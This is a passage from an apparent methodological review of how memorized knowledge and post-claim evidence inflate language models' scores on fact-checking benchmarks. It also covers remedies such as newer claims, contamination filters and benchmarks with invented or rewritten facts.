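| GPT-2-XL | −0.087 | −0.096 | 0.009 |

This is better evidence than the 0.582, but the contrast between 0.190 and 0.009 is less informative than it looks. GPT-2-XL's average confidence rose by only about 0.09, but that raised its recall by 29 points, so its confidence on many claims must have been just under one half. If a model's confidence barely varies from claim to claim, it can't differ much between true and false claims, whatever the cause.

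Before masking, Qwen answered "True" to 42% of the supported claims and only 15% of the refuted ones, so it had more "True" answers to lose on supported claims. Masking removed similar proportions of these answers, 69% on supported claims and 59% on refuted ones. If the placeholders had only made Qwen less likely to answer "True" to any claim, removing 65% of its "True" answers at random, the share of "True" answers would have fallen by 17 points more among supported claims than among refuted ones. The actual difference was 20 points. A general drop in "True" answers would also lower k, so k can't settle the question either.

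### Whether GPT-2-XL is good enough

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that GPT-2-XL lacks the later outcomes. Given lists of American presidents to complete, the model correctly named the winners of the 1992, 2000, 2008 and 2016 elections but got 2020 and 2024 wrong.

The control model also lacks ability. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 25.3% on MMLU, a four-choice exam on academic subjects where guessing earns 25%. On the AVeriTeC claims it scored 0.606 before masking, which is worse than always answering "refuted". Its accuracy and recall imply a k of about 0.10, against Qwen's 0.27. Lu and Setiawan warn that a control proves nothing if it shows no drop only because it performs badly, and this one comes close to that. If a model makes little use of names, its results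 can't show how much masking them hurts a capable model for reasons other than lost memories.

The GPT-2-XL result rules out the idea that placeholders push every model towards "False", but it can't establish that memory explains most of Qwen's fall. Memory very probably explains some of it, since the press covered many of these events heavily before Qwen's training ended, but the share is unknown.

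A better control would differ from the model under study only in when its training ended. Yan and colleagues built twelve such models, each with 1.3 billion parameters and the same design, with one cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024. A builder could run the masking probe on the 2018 and 2024 models. The placeholders themselves should affect both models similarly, so a larger fall in the 2024 model would suggest that it remembered material from the years between. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger family with 4 billion parameters. Its 2024 model scored 72.2% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense on which GPT-2-XL gets about 51%. But on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, it scored only 63.0%, compared with 79.0% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of the same size.

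Small models like these may remember too little to be useful. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models whether US economic growth in a given quarter was above or below 2%, giving them only the date. Six of seven ordinary models did better than dated models that could not have known the answers. But none did significantly better than the 2024 model from the same dated family, whose training covered every outcome, after correction for the seven comparisons. The researchers also could not show that the small dated models remembered anything. They tested only 100 quarters, and AVeriTeC's 2,554 claims would allow a more sensitive test.

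They also found that models that could not have known the outcomes still reached an AUC of up to 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5, because their expectations about dates and periods happened to fit the facts. To measure memory, a claim-only score should therefore be compared with what a model without the memories can score on the same items. On AVeriTeC, GPT-2-XL's k of 0.10 suggests that over a third of Qwen's 0.27 might need no knowledge of the outcomes. A more capable model without the memories might well score higher than GPT-2-XL.

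Builders can also use the model under study as its own control, by masking some claims from before its cutoff and some from after it:

effect of memory = fall in k on older claims − fall in k on newer claims

Only the older claims can be in the model's memory, while masking removes information from both the older and newer claims. Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison with their earnings calls and found no sign that GPT-4o-mini's estimates were more predictive before the cutoff. This method avoids comparing models of different ability, but the newer claims have to resemble the older ones in subject and difficulty. Telling a current model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is no substitute. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models kept recalling economic figures despite such instructions.

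### Evidence published after the claim

Evidence can also give a model hindsight. A page published after a claim may report how the matter turned out, which a fact-checker at the time could not have known. AVeriTeC's annotators were supposed to use only pages older than the claim, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this guarantee "approximate". When annotators could not find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-checking article, which might be days later. Google's estimates of when pages appeared are also sometimes wrong.

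Lu and Setiawan redated the evidence by looking for a publication date in each page's address and metadata. They found a reliable one for 2,232 of 5,565 answers, and 419 of those pages were newer than the claim. Another 40% of the answers had only the date when the Internet Archive saved a copy, and the remaining 19% had no date. A copy saved before the claim shows that the page already existed, but a later one doesn't show which came first, since the page may have been online for years before it was saved. Many of the copies were saved after the claim, probably because Schlichtkrull and colleagues had archived the evidence pages themselves.

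Lu and Setiawan then gave Qwen 2,513 claims, each with up to five of the answers most similar to it. In one run they allowed only answers that demonstrably predated the claim, and in the other they allowed all of them. Accuracy was 0.782 with the pre-claim evidence and 0.844 with all of it. (Without any evidence it was 0.753.)

| Claims | Number | Pre-claim evidence | All evidence | Gain (points) |
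|---|---|---|---|---|
| No datable pre-claim evidence | 1,361 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 9.0 |
| Some pre-claim evidence | 1,152 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 0.782 | 0.844 | 6.3 |

The "pre-claim evidence" run had no evidence for more than half of the claims, so for those claims the 9.0-point gain compares having evidence with having none. Lu and Setiawan therefore count only the 3.1 points as strict hindsight, and they treat that figure as an upper limit because their filter also removed older pages that they couldn't date.

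The 3.1 and 6.3 points refer to different sets of claims, although the paper's introduction describes the first as part of the second. Averaged over all 2,513 claims, the 3.1 points come to 1.4, and the other 4.9 of the 6.3 points come from the claims without datable pre-claim evidence. Some of those 4.9 points may be hindsight too. Everything the model read about such a claim was hindsight if no evidence existed when the claim appeared, but none of it was if the evidence was old and merely undated. The filter removed 68% of the answers that Qwen would otherwise have seen, and only 7.7% were provably newer than the claim. Hindsight could have added anything from very little to about 6 points.

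The same experiment on QuanTemp++, a benchmark of claims about numbers, produced a difference of only 0.05 points. Venktesh, Prabhu and Anand had collected the benchmark's evidence with Google-style "before:" filters, which limit a search to pages older than a given date (*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, 2025). About 91% of the evidence passed Lu and Setiawan's date check, and 70% of the claims had the same five answers in both runs, so there was little room for a difference.

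That doesn't show that the evidence is free of hindsight, because an old page can have new content. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions that had since been settled. For 71% of the questions, at least one page returned contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. One search about North Korean missile tests, with a cutoff in 2021, returned a database that dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Another result was a 2016 article that appeared beside a link to news of a December 2023 launch. Pages like these would pass a date check and appear in both of Lu and Setiawan's runs.

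Evidence published after a claim doesn't always rely on hindsight. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) counts evidence as leaked if it draws on someone's verification of the claim or gives information that was unknown when the claim appeared. One example is a claim from 2 March 2016 that Coca-Cola's "Share a Coke" campaign included a bottle for the Ku Klux Klan. The paper accepts a page from 30 March as evidence because the page reported the same incident without mentioning the false claim or its verification.

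The safest course for a builder is to save a copy of each page when collecting the claim and give that copy to the models. For older claims, a copy archived before the claim date is nearly as good. If neither exists, the builder should mark the evidence as undated so that users can report scores with and without it.

### Removing the knowledge from the model's activations

Lu and Setiawan also tried to stop a fact-checking system from using hindsight that its underlying model already has. They left Qwen unchanged and trained a small classifier on its internal activations. The classifier compresses these into a short vector and predicts the verdict from it. To measure leakage, they had a language model write a short statement of how events turned out for each claim. They then used a simple statistical model to predict the content of that statement, once from the evidence alone and once from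 the evidence and the vector together. The leakage score is the additional share of variance explained when the vector is included.

A training penalty or a shorter vector can reduce leakage, which is the information the vector carries about the outcome beyond what the evidence contains. On AVeriTeC with pre-claim evidence, a vector of eight numbers had a leakage of 0.168 and a macro-F1 of 0.607. Adding a small penalty lowered leakage by 0.039 and macro-F1 by 0.019. Shortening the vector to two numbers instead lowered leakage by 0.122 and macro-F1 by 0.030, so it removed about twice as much leakage for each point of macro-F1 lost.

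Neither method removed all the leakage. With a single number, leakage was still 0.029, and macro-F1 had dropped to 0.512. Part of the remaining leakage may not be hindsight. Of the statements about outcomes, 41% contained verdict or negation words, and these words were much more common for refuted claims. A vector that predicts the verdict will therefore also predict something about the statements, even if the model remembers nothing. Both methods also need access to a model's activations, so a benchmark builder can't apply them to most commercial models.

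When checking evidence for hindsight, a small difference in score between pre-claim evidence and all the evidence is reassuring only if the system has already shown a clear gain from evidence. In the experiment, the trained classifier scored about the same whether it learned from pre-claim evidence or from all of it, but it was making little use of either and did better on AVeriTeC with the claim alone. As the penalty increased, the advantage of the full evidence in recall on supported claims grew from 1.5 points to as much as 9.7, although results varied enough between training runs that only the direction is reliable.

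## Using claims newer than the model

A model can't have memorized the outcome of a matter that arose after its training ended, so the most direct safeguard is to test it on claims published after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Because newer models have later cutoffs, the benchmark's builder has to keep adding newer claims. Researchers call a benchmark that is updated this way dynamic.

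Claims newer than the model can't have appeared in its training data, but the facts needed to check them may have, unless those facts are also new. Checking the walrus claim, for example, didn't require any new facts.

### How the refilling works

*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) has 25,000 claims, 1,000 for each quarter from early 2020 to early 2026, and its builders have promised quarterly updates until at least the end of 2028. The claims come from 104 fact-checking organisations and 54 languages, and many include images or video. Software builds each batch in seven stages:

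1. Collect fact-checks through ClaimReview, a standard format in which publishers tag their articles with the claim and the verdict.
2. Keep those from members of two professional fact-checking networks.
3. Download the articles.
4. Find the posts in which the claims first appeared, with their images and video.
5. Have a language model rewrite each claim as a self-contained statement that doesn't reveal the verdict.
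6. Have four language models read the fact-check and turn its verdict into a score from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (sound), then average the four.
7. Have a language model correct some of the false claims, so that half of each batch is sound.

The last stage is necessary because only about 0.3% of the fact-checks concern accurate claims. People who evaluated 204 claims agreed with the automatic labels 97.5% of the time. Language model fees are about $660 a quarter.

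Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025) built *XFacta* from 2,400 posts that appeared on X between January 2024 and April 2025. Half are news posts from organisations such as CNN and the BBC, and half are posts that journalists or X's Community Notes had flagged as false. When newer posts are considered, a detector based on GPT-4o labels each one and explains its verdict, and a human reviewer decides whether to include it. A trial run produced 500 posts from June and July 2025, but He and colleagues report that the updates stopped that August. A reviewer who sees GPT-4o's answer first may also be inclined to accept it, which would turn the model's mistakes into labels. VeriTaS avoids this problem by starting from professional verdicts.

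### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

If memory inflates scores on older claims, accuracy without search should fall at the model's training cutoff. Three studies looked for this fall and reported different results, but two used samples poorly suited to finding it.

Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 3,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2022. Accuracy tended to be higher on later claims and did not drop suddenly after September 2021, the official cutoff of both models. They suggest that later training on human feedback had added newer knowledge, but a change in the mix of verdicts could have had the same effect. Their sample had equal numbers of each verdict overall, but not within each year. Without search, GPT-3.5 correctly classified 92% of the most blatant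 falsehoods but less than half of the claims in the three "true" categories, so a rising share of false claims would have raised its accuracy regardless of what it remembered.

*Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (Fontana, Corso and colleagues, 2025) found that open models had lower F1 scores on true claims from 2024 than on older true claims, but higher scores on false ones. F1 combines precision and recall, and it depends on how many claims of each kind the sample contains. The sample had 25 true and 25 false claims for each year from 2013 to 2023, but 30 true and 470 false claims for 2024.

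Suppose a model correctly labels 60% of true claims and 80% of false ones in every year. In the balanced years, its F1 is 0.67 on true claims and 0.73 on false ones. In 2024, it would answer "true" to 18 of the 30 true claims and 94 of the 470 false ones. Its F1 would drop to 0.25 on true claims and rise to 0.88 on false ones. The pattern that Fontana and colleagues found can therefore appear even when the model's knowledge has not changed.

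VeriTaS is better suited to the question because every quarter has the same balance. Rothermel and colleagues measured the mean squared error, the average squared distance between a model's score for a claim and the correct score. A model that always answers 0, for "not enough information", gets an error of about 1. Without search, the models' average error rose from roughly 0.6 on claims from before their cutoffs to above 0.8 on later claims. The error also rose on claims without images or video, so the growing share of video doesn't explain the increase.

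Newer claims could still be harder for some other reason. If so, models should also do worse on them when they can search the web. The published accuracies of eight models allow a rough check. The averages below are for a sample spread over all 25 quarters and for the claims from the first quarter of 2026, which is after all the models' cutoffs.

| | All quarters (%) | First quarter of 2026 (%) | Fall (points) |
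|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 73.9 | 62.9 | 11.0 |
| With search | 78.9 | 78.0 | 0.9 |

With search, Claude Opus 4.6 did much better on the newest claims than on the full range, for no obvious reason. Leaving it out changes the falls to 10.6 points without search and 3.5 with it. Most of the loss still occurs only when models can't search, as one would expect if they remember many of the older claims or the events behind them.

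Gemini 3 Flash, whose cutoff was January 2025, still labelled 81.4% of the claims from early 2026 correctly without searching, where giving every claim the same label would score 50%. With search it reached 90.5%, so the evidence gain was only 9 points.

Stage 7 of the pipeline may have made sound claims easier to identify, because nearly all of them are machine-written corrections and may share a recognisable style. Rothermel and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were slightly less accurate on the corrections than on sound claims in their original form, which suggests that prompted models don't benefit from the style. A small classifier could still learn it from thousands of labelled claims. On FEVER, a classifier of this kind exposed the give-away phrases.

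XFacta has a similar problem. GPT-4o, with a cutoff of October 2023, scored 70.8% without evidence on 240 of the posts, recognising 90.8% of the fake posts and 50.8% of the real ones. From those recalls, k, the estimated share of posts it could judge without guessing, is 0.42. Xiao and colleagues matched the real and fake posts by topic and image, but the real ones came from news organisations and the fake ones from accounts that spread rumours, so a model may be able to tell them apart by the writing alone.

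### New claims that rest on old facts

Some new claims can be checked against older facts, which is another reason models do well on them. He et al. tried to measure how common this is, counting a claim as contaminated when a model can supply the evidence for it from memory. They collected 901 English claims that fact-checkers had published between October and December 2025 and tested six models on them. The latest known cutoff was August 2025, for GPT-5.2, but the cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-122B are unknown.

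The researchers first asked each model to write a fact-checking article about the claim without searching. GPT-4o-mini then extracted the sentences of evidence from that article and from the one by human fact-checkers. The last step was to pair the two sets of evidence and score the match:

s = (1 / n) × max Σ f(m, h)

Here n is the number of pieces of evidence in the human article, and f(m, h) is the similarity between a piece m from the model's article and a piece h from the human one. Each piece can belong to only one pair, and "max" means choosing the pairs that give the highest total. For example, if the human article has four pieces of evidence and the model's has three, and the chosen pairs have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, then s = 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. Dividing by n penalises a model for evidence it misses. Extra evidence isn't penalised, so a model that writes more gets more chances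 to match.

He and colleagues measured similarity in three ways. The first, METEOR, compares words, and they kept AVeriTeC's threshold of 0.25 for it. The other two used small models that turn sentences into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. To set a threshold for these two, they had two annotators judge whether each of 180 claims was contaminated. The annotators agreed on 97.8% of the claims. A threshold of 0.6 matched their judgements best, with an accuracy of 75.6% for one measure and 82.2% for the other.

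Those accuracies are hard to interpret without a majority baseline. If the annotators judged 30% of the claims contaminated, then calling every claim uncontaminated would be 70% accurate, and 75.6% would be a small improvement. The threshold was also chosen using the same 180 claims, which makes the agreement look slightly better than it would on new claims.

Using newer claims reduces potential contamination but does not eliminate it. Between 17.09% (GPT-5.2) and 29.30% (Qwen) of the new claims exceeded the thresholds on all three measures and were counted as potentially contaminated. The word-based measure alone flagged 22% to 35%, and the looser of the other two flagged 39% to 56%. Average match scores were higher on AVeriTeC's older claims for every model and measure, by 3 to 5 points for word overlap and 6 to 11 for meaning.

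He and colleagues then read some of the flagged claims. The simplest case is a new claim about an old event. For example, on 1 November 2025, fact-checkers published an article on the claim that Ronald Reagan had signed a law in 1986 requiring emergency rooms to treat people regardless of immigration status. The claim was topical in 2025, but everything needed to check it had been on record for decades. Another claim was that people over 60 in the UK could get a free lifetime exemption from the television licence. A model could refute it if it knew the rule in force since 2020, which limits free licences to people over 75 who receive a certain benefit.

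To check the claim about Barron Trump's Senate run, a model had to combine two old facts, his age and the minimum age for senators. The model's article gave the same birth date and age limit as the human-written one and added that he would not turn 30 until 2036. That was enough for a match, although the model's training data couldn't show whether he had announced a run.

### Whether a match shows knowledge

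GPT-4o-mini, a small model with a cutoff of October 2023, was contaminated on 23.0% of the claims. GPT-5.2, which is far more capable and has nearly two more years of training data, was contaminated on 17.1%. If the match score mainly measured knowledge, one would expect the opposite. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini writes longer articles, or phrases its evidence more like a journalist. It also extracted the evidence, which might bias the scores towards its own prose. Switching to another extractor changed the average scores of three models by less than 2.5 points, but GPT-4o-mini was not one of them.

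A model can also match a human article by guessing well. Fact-checks of false claims often make similar points, such as that there is no record of the event, the person's office has made no such statement, or the picture comes from somewhere else. A model that suspects a claim is false can write such sentences without knowing anything about the case, and some of them will resemble what the fact-checker found.

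Similar claims can also contradict each other. "He was born in 2006" and "He was born in 2008" use nearly the same words and would probably score as a close match, but they can't both be true.

Errors in the other direction are likely too. He and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be too low, since a model can know enough to judge a claim without reproducing the fact-checker's particular evidence. Even AVeriTeC's human annotators fell short of the pass mark when compared with each other. The 17% to 29% range is best taken as a rough indication that the problem is common. Running the same procedure on a model trained only on much older text, as a control, would make the estimate more precise by showing how high the match scores go when a model can't know the recent facts.

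### The effect on scores

He and colleagues next ran all six models inside DEFAME, a fact-checking system that lets a model search the web over several rounds. For each model, they compared the claims flagged by all three measures with the rest.

| Model | Macro-F1, contaminated (%) | Macro-F1, other claims (%) | Fall in macro-F1 | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 61.22 | 49.88 | 11.34 | 7.78 |
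| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 61.07 | 52.50 | 8.57 | 10.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.68 | 52.81 | 4.87 | 8.16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.48 | 47.16 | 10.31 | 10.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.41 | 46.82 | 9.59 | 9.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.79 | 52.57 | 2.22 | 5.00 |

Every model did worse on the uncontaminated claims, by up to 11.34 points of macro-F1. Gemini 3.0 Flash ranked first on the contaminated claims but fourth on the uncontaminated ones, where GPT-5.2 ranked first. The new ranking is not fair either, because GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Gemini 3.0 Pro are within 0.31 points of each other in it, and each model has its own set of uncontaminated claims.

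The falls in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek were not statistically significant. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 8.16 points, more than Gemini 3.0 Flash's significant fall of 7.78, but the estimate for GPT-5.2 was less certain. It had only about 154 contaminated claims, compared with Flash's 181, and its accuracy was closer to 50%, where chance variation is largest. A standard calculation puts GPT-5.2's fall at 1.9 standard errors, Flash's at 2.1 and DeepSeek's at only 1.2. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96.

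He and colleagues conclude that contamination inflates scores. They compared contaminated claims with others from the same sources and the same three months, which is better than comparing old claims with new ones. They also checked that the two groups were alike in topic and style. On a scale where 100% means identical, the average similarity was 88.2% among contaminated claims, 89.9% among the others and 87.9% between the groups.

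The contaminated claims may still simply be easier to verify. The 1986 law has a Wikipedia page that any search will find, while little may have been written about a rumour from last week. Even a model with no memory of either would do better on the law. Claims with the same topic and style can still differ greatly in how easy their evidence is to find.

The search records fit both explanations. Qwen tried a new search angle 0.89 times per contaminated claim and 1.24 times per uncontaminated one, and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so 1.22 and 1.54 times. He et al. think memory leads the models straight to the right pages, but a model with no memory of a claim would also need fewer searches if its first one worked.

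The collected data could help show whether memory or ease explains the gap, because a claim may be contaminated for one model and not for another. If the claims that only Qwen can document from memory are also easier than average for GPT-5.2, ease explains at least part of the gap. If they are easier only for Qwen, memory is the better explanation. A builder could also run the models without search, where models that know the contaminated claims should do much better on them than on the rest.

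### What filtering costs

To test all six models on the same clean set, He and colleagues kept only the claims that fell below all three thresholds for every model. This left 154 of the 901 claims, or 17%.

The models' accuracies on these ranged from 49% to 64%. For an accuracy near 50%, the uncertainty is:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 154) = 0.040

95% margin = 1.96 × 0.040 = 0.079

A measured accuracy of 50% could thus reflect a true accuracy anywhere from about 42% to 58%. With all 901 claims, the margin of error would have been 3.3 points. To get a margin of 3 points after filtering, a builder would need about 1,070 surviving claims, which means collecting over 6,200 if only 17% survive. At the rate VeriTaS adds claims, 1,000 a quarter, that would take more than six quarters. Filtering for fewer models would help, since each additional model can only remove claims.

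Macro-F1 is even less certain because one class is so small. Of the 154 claims, 105 are refuted, 30 lack enough evidence and 19 are supported. A recall near 50% on 19 claims has a margin of error of about 22 points, and that class's F1 makes up a third of the macro-F1. DeepSeek came first with 55.93% and GPT-5.2 second with 51.66%, but a lead of that size could easily be luck.

Answering "refuted" every time would be right on 105 of 154 claims (68.2%), a higher accuracy than any of the six models achieved. The models are not useless, since the constant answer has a macro-F1 of only 27%. Correcting some of the false claims, as VeriTaS does, would balance the classes better but might introduce artefacts.

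### Requiring a recent fact

A builder can require each item to depend on something recent, instead of collecting new claims and then discarding those that old facts can settle. *LiveBrowseComp* does this for agents that search the web. The study began with the suspicion that such agents often use the web to confirm answers they would have given without searching.

The researchers tested the suspicion on a version of the older BrowseComp benchmark that comes with a fixed library of documents. They removed every document that supported a correct answer and let the agents search the rest. Given four attempts per question, six models correctly answered an average of 26.1% of the questions without tools, but only 6.2% when searching the stripped library. The agents had apparently abandoned correct answers that they could not confirm. Part of the drop may come from the prompts, since models answering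 without tools were told to make their best guess when uncertain, while those searching were given a standard prompt that called for rigorous research across several sources.

The search records are clearer evidence. In more than half of the queries, the key information came from the model's own reasoning and had not appeared in any earlier search result. Even when an agent retrieved a document supporting the answer, it used that document within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

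The new benchmark has 335 questions written by people, each depending on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from six regularly updated sources covering news, films, video games, software flaws, sport and earthquakes. Filters removed facts that were likely to change and famous events, which models might learn quickly through later training.

One question describes a software flaw disclosed in 2026 and asks in which year a flaw of the same type, with a severity rating 0.7 points higher, was found in an email marketing tool. The answer, 2020, is old, but identifying the earlier flaw depends on the new flaw's rating.

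Reviewers then tested whether each question needed its recent fact. They took the pages from the last 90 days that the question writer had used and searched for older pages that could replace them. If they could replace all of the recent pages, they discarded the question. This check would have caught the claim about the 1986 law, and it doesn't depend on what any particular model has memorized. But it takes a lot of human work, and the researchers list the cost per question as a limitation.

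Without tools, all the models scored below 2%. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops in its table range from 13.8 points (DeepSeek v3.2) to 35.8 (Seed 2.0). The researchers also had people attempt both sets of questions using web search, to check whether the new ones were harder. The participants solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is a better control for difficulty than any in He and colleagues' comparison, although questions that are equally hard for people need not be equally hard for an agent with a particular search engine.

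Some rankings changed a lot. For example, GLM 5.1 led DeepSeek v3.2 by 16.6 points on BrowseComp but trailed it by 3.7 on the new questions. The overall order changed less. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new benchmark was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With eleven models, that difference could be due to chance.

In a claim verification benchmark, a claim-only score near the majority baseline is equivalent to a score near zero without tools. Builders can apply the same check for older sources by searching, before they accept a new claim, for pages published before the cutoff that would settle it. If they find any, they can reject the claim or mark it as old.

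Even a claim that passes will not stay new. Rothermel and colleagues advise that only the most recent quarter of VeriTaS is generally suitable for reliable testing, and the facts behind LiveBrowseComp's first 335 questions will eventually enter training data too. Updating a benchmark makes scores from different editions hard to compare, because both the models and the questions have changed.

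## Inventing or altering the facts

Claims newer than the model soon grow old, and old facts settle some of them from the start. A builder can avoid both problems by changing the world that the claims describe, so that what a model learned in training no longer applies. The builder can mask the names, swap them for invented ones, rewrite the facts, or make up everything. The table does each of these to a FEVER claim about the American actor David Carradine and the 1970s television series *Kung Fu*. (The evidence is shortened, and the invented names are only illustrations.)

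| Version | Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | David Carradine was not in Kung Fu | Kung Fu is a television series starring David Carradine | Refuted |
| Masked names | ent0 was not in ent1 | ent1 is a television series starring ent0 | Refuted |
| Swapped names | Martin Hallowell was not in Iron Heron | Iron Heron is a television series starring Martin Hallowell | Refuted |
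| Rewritten facts | David Carradine was not in Kung Fu | David Carradine turned down the lead in Kung Fu and never appeared in it | Supported |
| Invented world | Ines Corvall was not in The Salt Ferry | A made-up cast list for The Salt Ferry that includes Ines Corvall | Refuted |

Only the rewritten version changes the verdict. If names are masked or swapped, a model that works out the original names can still answer correctly from memory. Changing the names also leaves annotation artefacts in place, so a model can answer correctly without identifying the originals, for example by answering "refuted" whenever it sees "was not".

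### Masked names

The masked version of the Carradine claim comes from *Constrained Fact Verification for FEVER* (Pratapa, Jayanthi and Nerella, 2020), which masked all of FEVER. Unlike the masking probe on AVeriTeC, this version keeps the evidence and uses the same marker for a name in both the claim and the evidence, so a model can still compare them. The masked names came from the titles of the Wikipedia pages that supplied the evidence.

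Three systems built on BERT lost between 3.2 and 6.3 points of accuracy on the masked claims. The simplest fell from 77.3% to 73.2%. Pratapa and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the systems relied on factual knowledge, but the systems had also not been trained on claims containing mask markers. After training on masked claims, the simplest system scored 75.7%, recovering 2.5 of the 4.1 points it had lost. More than half of its loss therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar format. The remaining 1.6 points may partly reflect the loss of ordinary information that names carry, such as whether a person is likely to be a man or a woman.

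The masking was also incomplete because it covered only names that appeared in page titles. The evidence about Carradine still mentioned a Shaolin monk called Kwai Chang Caine, which identifies the series to anyone who remembers it. A small model from 2020 may have missed that clue, but a current one probably wouldn't.

### Swapped names

Invented names read more naturally than markers. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two matching collections of over 6,000 encyclopaedia-style pages, one with real names and one with invented names. They started with connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model rename everything with a proper name. Vancouver became Metronis, and George Vancouver, the city's namesake, became Altheon Metronis. They shifted all dates by the same amount, which preserved their order and the intervals between them.

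A language model then wrote the pages about the renamed world and converted them to the real names afterwards. The order matters because a model writing about Austria might add facts about Vienna from memory, but it has none to add about an invented country.

Gu and colleagues measure what real names are worth to a model by the knowledge advantage gap:

knowledge advantage gap = performance on the real version − performance on the synthetic version

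They used two tasks, neither of which is claim verification. The one closer to it has 1,200 questions that require facts from several pages, such as who gave his name to the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born. Scores run from 0 to 100 and reflect how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. The table gives the gap in each setting.

| Model | No documents | One search | Repeated searches | Right documents supplied |
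|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.4 | 25.4 | 16.2 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.8 | 20.1 | 8.5 | −4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5 | 20.8 | 12.3 | −10.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.8 | 21.5 | 14.7 | −9.2 |

Without documents, the models scored 17 to 22 on the real version and less than 2 on the synthetic one, so the invented names had removed nearly all the benefit of memory. The last column is the closest to claim verification with gold evidence, since each model received ten pages, including the necessary ones. In that column, every model scored higher with the invented names. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 90.1 on the synthetic version and 88.1 on the real one.

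Gu and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the real world distracted the models from the text. The scoring may also have contributed, because a model that knows several names for a real place can answer correctly but use a different name from the expected one. Either way, there is no sign that invented names made the pages harder to use.

The gap persisted when models had to search, mainly because search worked less well in the synthetic version. With one search, GPT-5-mini's top five results included 56% of the necessary pages in the real version and 45% in the synthetic one. If a benchmark includes searching, its designers therefore can't attribute the whole gap to answers from memory.

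In the other task, models had to get from one page to another by clicking links. Six models succeeded more often with real names, by 15 to 31 percentage points when they could see only the links and by 9 to 22 points when they could also read the pages. With real names and only the links visible, GPT-5-mini mentioned something it had not yet seen on any page in 48% of its steps. It was using its knowledge to plan a route, which is sensible but would spoil a test of reading.

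Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found in *MemoReason* that invented names do make models somewhat less accurate. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten versions of every article with new names and numbers. Hand-checked rules kept the numbers consistent, so that, for example, the injured and the dead still added up to the total casualties. Annotation took about 200 hours, and almost half of the questions and answers drafted by a language model needed correcting.

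All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 points overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which means it made 78% more errors. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the new names and numbers, the losses were 6.5 to 8.1 points. Where the answers stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse. If the editing had only made the articles harder to follow, one would expect scores on these questions to fall as well.

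Yet the models were rarely reciting the real answer. When they got a reasoning question wrong on a fictitious version, their answer matched the real-world fact only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiar names must help in some other way, perhaps by making it easier to keep track of who did what. On a benchmark with two verdicts, a wrong verdict looks the same whether the model recalled a fact or misread the text. Asking the model to state the detail its verdict depends on would help distinguish these errors.

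The two projects may have reached different conclusions because Gu and colleagues generated new pages, while Tighidet and colleagues edited Wikipedia text that probably appears many times in models' training data.

### How disguises fail

∞Bench, a benchmark for long texts, includes novels in which its builders changed the names of the main characters and other important entities. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) report in a footnote to *One Thousand and One Pairs* that GPT-4-Turbo, given excerpts from these altered novels, recognised the originals and identified the changes. They don't say how many excerpts they tried, but the result is easy to believe because the original novels are available online and the altered versions keep the plot, the setting and most of the prose.

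Short texts can also reveal which real things they describe. Gu and colleagues point out that renaming Tokyo "Torioka" still suggests Japan, and that a mountain 8,848 metres high is recognisable as Everest under any name. The element einsteinium identifies Einstein even if he has been renamed. They excluded measurements such as a mountain's height from the data and removed pages with clues like einsteinium.

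As a final check, they told GPT-5-mini that each page described something real under a false name and asked it to guess the real subject. They deleted every page whose subject it identified. This check accounted for about half of the $372 they spent on language models. The test is strict because a model taking the benchmark gets no such hint, but a stronger model might recognise pages that GPT-5-mini couldn't, so a builder should repeat the check with the strongest model available.

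### Rewritten facts

If the facts change, recognising the original item no longer helps. A model that answers from its memory of Carradine in *Kung Fu* will get the rewritten item wrong.

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, automated this kind of rewriting for four question-answering benchmarks. Their procedure has three steps:

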